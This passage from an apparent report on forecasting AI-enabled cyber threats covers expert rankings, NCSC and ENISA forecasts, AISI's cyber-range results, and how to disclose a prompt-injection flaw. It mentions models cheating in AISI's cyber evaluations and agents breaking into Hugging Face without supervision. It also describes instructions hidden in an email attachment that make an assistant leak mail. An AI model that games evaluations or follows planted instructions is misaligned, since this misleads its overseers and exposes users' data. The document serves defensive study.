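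The organisers had gathered examples from research papers, news and fiction, and they opened each session with a briefing on possible crimes. Groups of four to six people then rated these crimes, and any they thought of themselves, on four scales: harm, benefit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it was to stop. For each scale, a group arranged sticky notes on a grid of 16 squares in seven columns, with four squares in the middle column and one at each end. The grid prevented groups from rating every crime as extreme, since they could place only one as the most harmful.

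The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and adjusted the four scales so that they were comparable. They then calculated each crime's severity as the smaller of two sums:

severity = min(achievability + difficulty of stopping it, harm + criminal benefit)

Suppose a crime scores 2.5 for harm plus benefit but −0.5 on the other sum, because hardly anyone could carry it out. Its severity is the lower sum, −0.5. A crime with sums of 1.1 and 1.3 has a severity of 1.1, so it ranks higher. The formula keeps high-impact but impractical crimes out of the top places. However, a crime that is easy to stop can still rank high if it is very easy to commit. Attacks with driverless vehicles, for example, reached the top group even though participants expected existing barriers and traffic restrictions to work against them.

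*‘Deepfakes’ Ranked As Most Serious AI Crime Threat* (Machine Learning Times, 2020), a reprint of UCL's press release, gives the number of threats as 20. UCL's full write-up also describes 20, although its summary gives 18.

| Group | Threats |
|---|---|
| High (6) | Audio and video impersonation (ranked first), driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news |
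| Medium (8) | Military robots, fraudulent "AI" products, data poisoning, learning-based cyberattacks, attack drones, cutting people off from online services, tricking face recognition, market manipulation |
| Low (6) | Exploiting biased algorithms, burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, forged art and music (ranked last) |

Later events support treating impersonation as a top concern. Participants expected fakes that could hold a conversation, and Microsoft's red team later built a system that could try to talk someone into a scam by voice. Real cases have followed. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to foreign ministers and others.

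There is also evidence of AI-generated tailored phishing, in which each deceptive message is written for one particular victim. The 2025 annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attackers using AI to fully automate such campaigns, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog.

The evidence on disrupting AI-controlled systems is weaker. The participants had imagined a breakdown of food logistics. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that in October 2026 hackers manipulated refrigeration controls in French supermarkets, pushed some units above 50°C and forced shops to discard food. But the article doesn't indicate that AI ran the controls or helped the hackers, so the case confirms a danger of connected equipment in general.

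The workshop probably ranked learning-based cyberattacks too low. Participants thought tailored, large-scale attacks would be harmful and profitable, but they were less sure that anyone could carry them out. In autumn 2026 the NCSC described cheap, persistent, automated attacks on organisations in many sectors.

Forgery, at the bottom of the list, was judged difficult because an AI system could imitate a painter's style in a digital image but couldn't produce a physical canvas that would get past an auction house. The same category included music, which never had that obstacle, and AI programs now produce finished songs on request. Forgery may still deserve a low rank because it does less harm than blackmail, but its feasibility needs a new rating.

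Some of the ranks express value judgements, which evidence cannot overturn. The organisers explained that AI-assisted stalking scored low on harm because it has one victim at a time, though they acknowledged that it can be extremely damaging. A domestic violence charity might have ranked it near the top using the same facts. Current events also influenced the scores. A story about an AI text generator broke during the workshop, and the organisers cited it to support the high achievability score for fake news.

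### What became of the 2018 scenarios

Brundage and colleagues illustrated the threats they described with short stories. They were looking five years ahead, to early 2023. They wrote that the stories were not "definitive forecasts", that some might prove impossible or never happen, and that others were already happening in a limited form. No outcome could therefore prove the whole collection wrong, but individual stories can still be compared with events.

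In one story, Jackie manages a company's security robot. An advert for model trains catches her eye, and she opens a brochure that steals her password. An AI system had chosen the bait from her online profile, and a freelancer had built the infected file. When the story appeared, there was no known public record of an attack that used AI, only of researchers' demonstrations. The automated campaigns in the NCSC's 2025 review match the general idea, though the review came out more than two years after the deadline. The story itself can't be judged right or wrong, because nobody can check whether such an attack happened somewhere.

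Another story concerns WannaLaugh, a piece of ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). Large companies first use AI to find and repair vulnerabilities. A year or two later, criminals adopt the same techniques, infect hundreds of millions of mostly older devices and force tens of millions of people to pay €300 each. The story was right that neglected systems would suffer most. The predicted epidemic has not happened, and in November 2026 the NCSC was still forecasting a much smaller event by 2028, a ransomware attack on British infrastructure that uses AI-powered malware. The mechanism was plausible, but because the story gave numbers, we can say that the scale it predicted was wrong for the period.

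In a scenario by Brundage and colleagues, a cleaning robot called SweepBot slips in among a German ministry's own robots, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The scenario illustrated a wider threat, terrorists' use of commercial technology. No such assassination is publicly known, but part of the wider threat was real before publication, and they noted that Islamic State was already attaching explosives to hobbyists' drones. Neither fact is much evidence of how well they could predict new threats.

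The last story is about Avinash, who writes angry posts about corruption and buys smoke bombs for a protest. A police system flags him as a threat, and an officer tells him he can't argue with 99.9 per cent accuracy. He could, because even a system that accurate can flag mostly innocent people. If ten people in a city of a million were planning violence, and the system classified 99.9 per cent of both the violent and the peaceful correctly, it would flag about ten dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. The story is too vague to judge as a forecast. One reader could say it had come true once any police force used a risk score, while another could insist on an arrest before a protest.

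A testable version of the phishing story might have predicted that, by February 2023, a police force or security company would publicly document a campaign against at least 1,000 people in which software chose the victims and wrote the messages without human help. This prediction is less memorable than the story of Jackie's trains, but an organisation that wants both memorable stories and testable claims can put a prediction like this under each story.

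### How ENISA ranked threats for 2030

Official bodies have tried to forecast threats more systematically. In 2022, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a list of threats for 2030, and it later asked experts to reassess the list. *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (Mattioli and Malatras, 2024) describes the reassessment, which used a Delphi survey. In a Delphi survey, experts give their judgements separately, see feedback on the group's answers and can then revise their own. The method is meant to stop a senior or talkative person from dominating.

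ENISA invited 33 experts to take part in a survey in autumn 2023. Of the 24 who did, only 13 completed the whole survey and returned to it repeatedly. The experts scored each threat's impact and likelihood, and ENISA multiplied the two averages to get a combined score. An attack on the software components that many products share came first, with 4.21 for both impact and likelihood and a combined score of about 17.7. "Abuse of AI" came ninth. "AI disrupting/enhancing cyber attacks" came 16th out of 21, below the manipulation of emergency response systems, with 3.07 for impact, 3.19 for likelihood and a combined score of 9.78.

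The low rank for AI-enhanced attacks looks like a mistake after the events of 2026, although the target year is still four years away. The experts' likelihood scores for that threat had a standard deviation of only 0.54, among the lowest in the survey. Mattioli and Malatras treat low spread as a sign of consensus, but experts who agree closely can still be wrong.

The list also mixes different kinds of items. A shortage of skilled staff, ranked second, makes many attacks easier, so its score overlaps with theirs. Comparisons between the two rounds are also unreliable, because the 2022 scores were whole numbers while the later ones were averages, and because a threat that started with the top score of 5 could only stay level or fall.

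One participant objected that the method, which rates known threats by how much more or less likely they are becoming, leaves people blind to threats from outside their current way of thinking. The accompanying workshop gives this objection some support, since participants rated eight of the nine existing trends they discussed as speeding up. In May 2026, ENISA's *Foresight* page still presented the ranking from March 2024.

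### How the NCSC expressed its judgements

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research. It attaches a graded probability term to each judgement rather than ranking threats. British government analysts share a yardstick that ties each term to a range of percentages, so that "likely" means the same thing to the writer and the reader. The ranges have gaps between them because analysts can rarely tell a 76 per cent chance from a 79 per cent one.

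| Term | Approximate chance | A judgement from May 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI tools will increase attacks on systems that lack available security fixes | Supported |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI will increase intrusions by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of threat | Supported so far |
| Likely | 55–75% | AI will make security "at scale" increasingly important | Too vague to assess |
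| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag | Hard to assess without a measure of vulnerability |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks | Probably happened |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Almost impossible to get wrong |

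Support for the first two judgements comes from the NCSC itself. *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper O Liberal, relays the agency's report of a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers combined agent software designed for authorised break-in tests with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. They took some services offline and broke into some systems. None of the vulnerabilities was new, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

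The judgement on full automation has fared worse. The NCSC expected skilled people to remain involved in advanced attacks until 2027, but nobody directed OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The judgement was about whether fully automated attacks would be developed, and on the most natural reading they have been. A defender could reply that the agents belonged to a laboratory, that no criminal group is publicly known to have done the same, or that the attack was not "advanced", a word the NCSC left undefined. The change was quick, since *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024) had found no evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human help.

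If the NCSC's analysts use "unlikely" correctly, about three in ten of the events they describe that way will happen, so one miss doesn't show that they were careless. Checking whether they use the word correctly requires a large collection of judgements, and numerical forecasts are easier to score.

The NCSC's broadest judgement, made in January 2024, was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. This is difficult to check, even though that period is over and the agency publishes counts of incidents. POST, the UK Parliament's research service, gives 204 "nationally significant" incidents out of 429 in the 2025 review. For the year to August 2026, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80 such incidents out of 337 that needed the agency's support.

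On these figures, serious incidents fell by more than 60 per cent. But Daily Maverick (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying in April that the agency was still handling about four a week. At that rate there would have been more than 80 between September and April alone. Perhaps his average covered an earlier period, or the agency changed its categories. The counts also include only incidents that reach the NCSC and don't separate those in which AI played a part, so they can't show whether the forecast was right. Analysts who forecast an increase should say which figures they will use to check it.

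The NCSC's newer judgements are somewhat easier to test. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* cites a mid-2026 judgement that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities at scale in ageing technology across critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that in November the agency judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028. The second judgement specifies an event, a target and a date, but it will still be difficult to prove that AI powered the malware, because a program written with AI can look like any other.

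ENISA published its scores and described its participants, so a critic can see where a ranking came from, but events could not prove a rank of 16th wrong. The NCSC makes forecasts that events could prove wrong, but gives few reasons for them. Hamin and Scott noted that the public version of its 2024 assessment did not explain its reasoning in detail. The email company should give dated probabilities, as the NCSC does, and, like ENISA, publish its average scores and how widely the experts' answers varied.

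### From imagination to evidence

Scenarios are still hypothetical after they have been ranked. Goldstein and Sastry, who worked at Georgetown University and OpenAI, proposed three questions to assess whether a particular AI system is likely to serve a particular malicious use. They ask whether the system can do it at all (plausibility), how well it does it compared with attackers' existing methods (performance), and whether anyone does it in practice (observed use). Tailored phishing is a good example because there is evidence on each question.

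One successful demonstration can be enough to show that a threat is plausible. Brundage and colleagues described an early one by researchers at the security company ZeroFox, whose automated system wrote tweets matched to each user's interests and got many people to click on a link. A failed test is harder to interpret. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a system may fail only because the testers used a poor prompt or didn't give it the right tools. They suggest a safety margin, so that a threat counts as plausible if a system comes close to succeeding.

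**Performance.** Attackers will adopt a new method only if it beats the old one. In an invented example, a fraudster spends $20 of labour on each hand-written message and one in 20 works, so each victim costs $400. Generic mass emails cost a tenth of a cent each and one in 100,000 works, so each victim costs $100. If an AI system writes tailored messages for 10 cents each and one in 50 works, each victim costs $5. A test therefore has to compare the cost per victim across methods, because finding that AI messages are convincing doesn't establish that criminals would switch to them.

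Hamin and Scott judged that AI most clearly helped both skilled and unskilled hackers with social engineering (manipulating people into giving attackers access). They also tested technical hacking by having four people, three of whom had never written code, attempt practice challenges with ChatGPT or a search engine. The AI helped novices produce working commands faster, but they struggled to notice when it was wrong. The experiment was too small to estimate the size of the benefit.

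Investigators can look for criminal use of AI in AI companies' monitoring, journalists' reports and incident databases. The automated campaigns in the NCSC's 2025 review show that criminals already use AI for phishing, but not how many people fell for the messages. Criminals hide their work, so investigators mostly see the careless ones, and an absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

Tailored phishing is therefore no longer a future threat for the email company. The company should have its red team measure how often such messages deceive its assistant, rather than keep debating whether the attacks will happen. It can spend its scanning budget on threats that have only reached the first stage.

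### Whether published scenarios help attackers

UCL published a list of crimes ranked partly by how profitable and achievable they are, which could help criminals choose new crimes to attempt. Critics of such exercises worry about information hazards like this, where true information can do harm if it spreads.

The usual reply is that attackers rarely lack ideas. The attacks since September 2026 support this, because they used common tools against known vulnerabilities. Horne made a similar point in November when he attributed the danger to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, and denied that AI had created new ways to attack. Defenders are also more numerous and less alert than attackers. A criminal needs to think of a threat only once, but thousands of companies have to hear about it before they can prepare.

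This reply is weaker when the main thing attackers lack is the idea, for example when a scenario identifies a valuable target that nobody has thought to attack. Forecasters can then warn the likely victims privately and publish a version without the target. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check reasoning they haven't seen, as with the NCSC's assessments. In most cases a scenario is useful to defenders if it gives the type of attack, the likely victims, the result and the warning signs. The email company could tell its customers to expect long, friendly and entirely automated correspondence from fraudsters, without revealing which of its filters such messages would get past.

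## Forecasting capability from measurements

Expert rankings like ENISA's start from opinion, but a forecaster can start from test results when somebody has measured the same ability several times. The forecaster chooses a measure connected with a real threat, tests successive AI models on it, fits a trend and states how far off the trend might be. Someone also has to decide in advance which result will trigger action, and compare the forecast with events once its date has passed. Security specialists already forecast from data on ordinary software vulnerabilities.

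### Exploit scores and vulnerability counts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST (the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams), an association of teams that handle security emergencies, publishes scores for the vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue and updates them daily. The scores come from a statistical model trained on records of past attacks, with inputs that include the product's maker, the age of the vulnerability and whether anyone has published an exploit for it.

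Two rates, coverage and efficiency, describe how accurate such scores are. Suppose the email company's servers have 1,000 known vulnerabilities, attackers will exploit 20 of them in the next month, and the company repairs the 30 with the highest scores. If 12 of the 20 are among those 30, coverage is 60 per cent (12 of 20) and efficiency is 40 per cent (12 of 30). Repairing more vulnerabilities would usually raise coverage and lower efficiency. Both rates include only detected attacks.

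FIRST also forecasts how many new CVE records will appear each year. In February, FIRST (2026) gave a median forecast of 59,427 for 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Both ends of the interval differ from the median by a factor of 1.98, so FIRST was 90 per cent sure that the total would be within about a factor of two of its median forecast.

In June, FIRST raised the estimate to about 66,000, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)*. By then some people thought the February forecast had failed badly. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) put publications from January to April 46 per cent above the forecast, but it gave the forecast as 43,757 instead of the 59,427 FIRST had announced. Its figures imply that about 20,300 records appeared in those four months. FIRST's median, spread evenly over the year,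 would have produced about 19,500 by the end of April, so the excess was nearer 4 per cent.

The count then moved further ahead. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, cites Gamblin's finding that nearly 50 per cent more vulnerabilities were published in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If the full year shows the same increase over the 2025 total of 48,185, the total for 2026 will be about 72,000, which is above both of FIRST's estimates but well inside the February interval.

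Even a correct forecast of the yearly total would be of little use for judging danger. Gamblin attributes almost all of the early excess to increased activity at two organisations and denies that software suddenly became less secure. Trend Micro reports that the share of critical vulnerabilities has roughly halved. If the total rises by half while the critical share halves, the number of critical vulnerabilities falls by a quarter. The yearly total helps a company decide how many people it needs to read vulnerability records. EPSS is a more direct measure of the threat because it forecasts attacks.

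### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

For AI, the most common measure of this kind is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert would need, however long the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute calculates it for hacking:

1. AISI collects self-contained tasks in which the solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a target.
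2. It assigns each task an expert's completion time. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
3. Each model attempts the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
4. From the success rates on short and long tasks, AISI estimates the length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

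Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. It may still fail at some tasks that take a person five minutes and succeed at others that take an hour, because what is hard for people is not always hard for AI.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time. It estimated eight months in November 2025 and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, using models released since late 2024. From METR's tests of software engineering, a broader skill, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. The similar results make it less likely that AISI's trend is a quirk of its own tasks.

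If the time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is 2^(t/d) times its present length. The table applies this formula starting from a model with a time horizon of 16 minutes.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Time horizon after 12 months | Time needed to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 128 minutes | 20 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 23 months |
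| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 39 months |

Shortening the doubling time from eight months to four nearly triples the one-year forecast. It raises the two-year forecast eightfold, from about two hours to about 17.

A forecast therefore needs an interval as well as a best guess. AISI recalculated its February estimate several times, leaving out a different model each time, and got doubling times from 4.1 to 5.0 months. After a year, these would give time horizons of 122 and 84 minutes. The range of doubling times reflects only the choice of models, so it doesn't allow for a change in the trend. AISI's estimate from three months earlier lies far outside that range.

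The trend changed, or at least the next models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either doubling time implied. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months from that model's, they would have reached eight hours in about August 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to measure Mythos Preview's time horizon precisely, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend for the best models. Both could explain some of the 15-month difference, but probably not all of it.

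### The simulated company networks

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. They resemble a real break-in more than isolated tasks do, because the model has to plan and carry information from one stage to the next. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

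| Network | Model | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
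| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest of these networks. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate route to the goal, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers planted none in this one. The models had to obtain a credential for the main administrator account in the research part of the network without hints.

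Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models developed new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The conditions of the test affect how much these results say about real companies:

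- AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated defences ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials.
- AISI had disabled one group of Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines' security updates dated from before September 2026.
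- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment.
- The models had no internet access, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier than one on a well-defended company, but others may have made it harder than a real break-in. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results, which AISI called "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

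GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent. The result doesn't support a similar estimate for other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

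### Whether any forecast anticipated the result

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report, adds that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year and that progress was still faster than predicted.

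One could defend the prediction by arguing that the setup error made the network easier than the one AISI had in mind. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, did not use this defence. He said AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Forecasters can avoid such arguments by deciding in advance how they will treat a faulty test.

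The task-length trend correctly indicated rapid progress, but it could not show when this event would happen. AISI had written in the spring that its evidence did not indicate when AI would reach a particular threshold or how well the models would perform against defended systems. None of these forecasts predicted what GPT-6 Astra did, and neither did the NCSC's 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

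### Sudden jumps and saturated tests

Extrapolating a trend requires scores that change gradually, and a pass/fail test may show no change until a model is good enough to pass. For example, someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy would have seen repeated failures and had no trend to extrapolate.

Long attacks make this worse because one failure can spoil all the work before it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with the same, independent probability. At 90 per cent per step, the model completes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time. This rises to 19 per cent at 95 per cent per step, and to 72 per cent at 99 per cent. An observer who records only complete attacks would therefore see a modest improvement at each step as a change from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so this calculation is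 only a rough guide.

Another evaluator's results fit this explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These gains are large for one generation, but much smaller than the change on Zero Energy from no successes to an unbroken run of successes. GPT-6 Astra's ability to do original research may also have made a difference that no measure of its predecessors would have revealed.

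Evaluators can get earlier warning by recording partial progress. On The Last Ones, the April version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Counting only full successes would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero, the same as a model that could not complete a single step.

A test becomes saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so a more capable successor could not score higher. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text, may also be close to saturation. RAND wants evaluators to add active defenders to their tests.

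AISI's task-length measure has nearly reached the same point. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and without its limit of 2.5 million tokens the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The limit keeps the results comparable but understates what a well-funded attacker could do. AISI has found that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. It has found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations too, so evaluators have to check that a model earned its score before adding the score to a trend.

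When a test is close to saturation, the cost of each success can still be informative. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer model did so at about 60 per cent lower cost.

### From the best model to a planning date

AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, but OpenAI's customers use them with safeguards on. Developers can also restrict who gets access to a closed model. Neither precaution works for long on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards and no company can cut off its users. An important date for the email company is therefore when an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra at hacking.

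*Open-weight models*, a page by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that lag holds, open-weight models would match the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in March or April 2027. They would match those of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in May or June.

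Other estimates give different dates. In July, AISI found that recent open-weight models lagged closed models in performance by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. On that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra could appear as early as January. Haigh used a lag of four to six months and told British organisations to expect comparable open models "during 2027".

All these dates assume that open-weight developers will catch up with a sudden jump as quickly as they caught up with gradual progress. AISI cautioned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The company can check the assumption against Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in April. With a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight model should have been able to do the same by October or November. If none can, the company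 has some reason to move its date later. It should not assume it is safe until that date, because an attacker might jailbreak a closed model first.

A forecast date is useful only if it leads to a decision, and OpenAI has a threshold for this purpose called "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, and it increased its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof.

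The email company needs to set its threshold below the level it fears, because preparation takes time. Suppose it would be in danger once openly available models had a time horizon of eight hours, and it needs six months to rebuild its defences. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, the company should start work when it reaches about 4 hours 45 minutes; if it doubles every four months, at about 2 hours 50 minutes. If the company plans for a doubling time of eight months but the true one is four, it will have only three months to do six months' work. When starting late would be much worse than starting early, the company should plan for the shorter doubling time.

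### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is a standard way to grade probability forecasts. For each forecast, the scorer writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts this from the probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to every question gets 0.25.

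Suppose the email company made four forecasts in January 2026 and scored them at the end of the year. The first three outcomes are invented.

| Forecast for 2026 | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor discloses a theft of mail through its AI assistant | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The company's AI supplier withdraws its current model | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A customer loses money to a cloned voice | 20% | No | 0.04 |
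| An AI model takes over AISI's hardest simulated network | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The average score is about 0.24, barely better than answering "50 per cent" every time would earn, although three of the four forecasts were good. If the company had given the last event a 40 per cent chance, its score would have been about 0.13. Squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily, which is appropriate here because a 10 per cent forecast might have led the company to cancel its preparations.

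The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70 per cent, and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100 per cent.

If a forecaster's 90 per cent intervals are well set, about nine in ten of them should contain the true value. FIRST's interval for 2026 is so wide that it will probably contain the true value, and one year's result is weak evidence of whether FIRST sets its intervals well.

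EPSS produces thousands of forecasts that can be checked after a month, so its users can soon tell if the scores have become unreliable. Forecasts of AI capability are much rarer, and one unexpectedly strong model can make many of them wrong at once. The email company would learn faster from questions it can settle every three months, such as whether the cost of solving Zero Energy will fall below $50 or whether an open-weight model will complete The Last Ones.

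## Reporting a flaw in another organisation's AI system

Red teams and forecasters usually work for the organisation they are trying to protect. Outsiders also find many flaws, either by accident or by looking for them. An outsider usually can't fix the flaw, may not know who can, and may have broken the product's terms of use by looking for it.

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper uses the email company's assistant, and it drafts a reply to an address found only in an attached invoice. She suspects that a stranger could hide instructions in an attachment and make the assistant leak her emails. In this invented case, the email company makes the product, but a developer called Larch trained the open-weight model behind it. A hosting company called Quayside runs the model on its servers and supplies a filter that should catch planted instructions.

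### Staying within authorised testing

Like the researcher who tested the clinics' booking program, the bookkeeper uses two accounts of her own and invented messages, so she never reads anyone's real mail. Companies' rules for testers often require this kind of care. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, testers may exploit a vulnerability only as far as necessary to prove it exists. They must stay out of other people's accounts and may not keep any data they come across.

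Careful testing can still be legally risky. Many countries make unauthorised access to a computer a crime even if the motive is good, and a company can close a tester's account or sue her for breaking its terms. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they know the problem first-hand but also stand to gain from better terms for testers.

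A safe harbor is an organisation's promise not to pursue people who test its systems in good faith, and it removes some of this risk. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy, but it alone decides whether they acted in good faith. The policy also excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate address, but it is unclear whether the promise covers the testing behind those reports.

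In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a safe harbor for AI testing. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. They also agree not to sue, to waive some restrictive terms of use, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

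The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the email company adopted it, the bookkeeper could attack the assistant without risk from the email company. But her attack would also pass through Quayside's filter, and the email company can't give permission on Quayside's behalf. A company's promise also can't stop a prosecutor. She can avoid part of the problem by downloading Larch's model and testing it on her own computer, without using anyone else's servers.

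US copyright law creates a further risk because it restricts bypassing the technical locks on protected software. Longpre and colleagues note that the US Copyright Office grants limited exemptions for research. These lapse unless the government renews them every three years, so testers should read the current wording. An exemption doesn't release anyone from a company's terms of use.

### Preserving evidence and finding the cause

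The bookkeeper should immediately record what happened, because a company can replace the model behind an online service without telling users, and then nobody outside the company can reproduce the original behaviour. She should note the time, her settings, the exact input, the full output, and how often the flaw did and did not appear.

She also needs to record how she reached the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need reports to state the model, its version, the access route and the user's location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

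The attack works in 14 of her first 20 attempts. OpenAI, for example, accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time, and 20 attempts are too few to be confident that it does. An attack with a true success rate just under half would still succeed 14 or more times in nearly 6 per cent of such tests. After 20 more attempts, she has 28 successes in 40. The same attack would succeed at least that often in less than 1 per cent of 40-attempt tests.

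Because all the mail is invented, she can keep it as evidence. If a real customer's message appears, she should stop without saving it, note that it appeared, and tell the company.

She then runs two more tests to find out whose flaw it is.

| Where she puts the planted text | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
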